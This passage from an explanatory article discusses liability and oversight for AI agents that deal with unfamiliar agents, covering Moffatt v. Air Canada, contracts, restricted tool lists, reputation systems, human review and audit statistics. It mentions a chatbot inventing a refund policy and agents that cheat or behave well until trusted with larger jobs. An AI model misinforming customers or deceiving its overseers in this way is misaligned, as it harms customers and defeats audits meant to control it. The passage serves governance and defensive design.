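Courts have also held companies responsible for what their software tells customers. *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline to a refund policy its chatbot had invented. The European Union's revised product liability rules cover defective AI systems placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They compensate individuals for harm, so they would not cover the machinery company's loss on a mistranslated contract.

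Between businesses, contracts mostly settle who is liable for what an agent does. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* reports that British and Singaporean reviews both found existing contract and negligence law could handle many cases but needs adapting. One party can accept liability for an agent's actions, and the contract can limit how much that party pays. But this promise helps only if the company can find the translator's operator and the operator can pay, so software that admits unfamiliar agents should treat it as weak protection on a small job.

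### What Reid and colleagues advise

For organisations that share a framework, Reid and colleagues recommend human review of consequential actions, such as purchases above a set value. The framework can reduce the number of mistakes that reach a reviewer. It can define terms such as "delivery" and require both agents to confirm the deal in a standard format before it takes effect. It can also add a cooling-off period, during which either principal can cancel. The organisations should agree beforehand who will settle disputes and how they will report incidents to each other.

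In open environments, the simplest protection is to restrict what the agent can do. Reid and colleagues suggest a short list of tools, a narrow goal and a fixed operating procedure. Testers should then attack the agent from outside and try to break its limits from within. A customer-service agent that can only look up orders and give standard answers can deal with any stranger, because a stranger could make it do very little.

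An organisation that gives its agent more freedom needs a written policy that states which strangers the agent may deal with, how much it may risk, what evidence it needs and when it must withdraw. Reid and colleagues also recommend limits on how fast an agent acts and how much it uses in total.

Some of the controls they describe are beyond any single organisation:

- An issuer of agent identities that most parties trust, with a reliable way to announce revocations.
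- A reputation system that resists Sybil identities and encourages honest negative reports. Language models that summarise feedback tend to give praise too much weight.
- A way to halt or reverse a failure that is spreading across several platforms. It is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's transactions.
- Monitoring that can detect a pattern across many organisations' agents when each organisation sees only its own.

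Until these exist, the machinery company's rules have to assume that its warnings will arrive late.

### A person in every consequential decision, or rules and audits

The best reason to keep a person in each consequential decision is that a rule covers only what its author foresaw. In an example from Armesto and Kolb, a company may let an employee draft one payment and approve another, but forbid anyone to do both for the same payment. Software that checks each step separately would miss a violation. A rule can cover this combination once somebody has thought of it, but a person can notice a suspicious combination that nobody has written down. Audits find the problem only after the harm, which is too late when the act is irreversible.

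The best reason to rely on rules and audits is that people cannot give full attention to hundreds of decisions a day. A reviewer who clicks through 200 approvals adds little protection but may still take the blame. Tomašev and colleagues call this a moral crumple zone, in which a person has no real control over the outcome and is there mainly to absorb liability. The company can also test a rule on past cases before using it, and a single correction applies to every agent. But a bad rule can admit hundreds of dishonest agents in a day, while a reviewer's mistake admits one.

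The two positions differ less than they seem to when few decisions are consequential. In the example, one person could spend ten minutes on each of the 30 escalated cases and finish in five hours. If the organisation treated 500 cases a day as consequential, spending ten minutes on each would take 83 hours a day. It would have to hire about 14 reviewers working six hours a day, accept hasty reviews or move some cases to the allow list.

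For that last choice, Zhu and Cai propose giving agents more authority only where there is evidence that the organisation can trace actions, limit authority, detect failures and recover from them. The organisation could escalate every task of a new type at first, then allow the type once it has a good record. If 300 random audits in a row find no cheating, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those strangers cheat, provided the audits would have caught it. At 20 audits a day, 300 audits take 15 days. A stranger that behaves well until it gets a larger job would still pass, so the exposure limit should stay in place.
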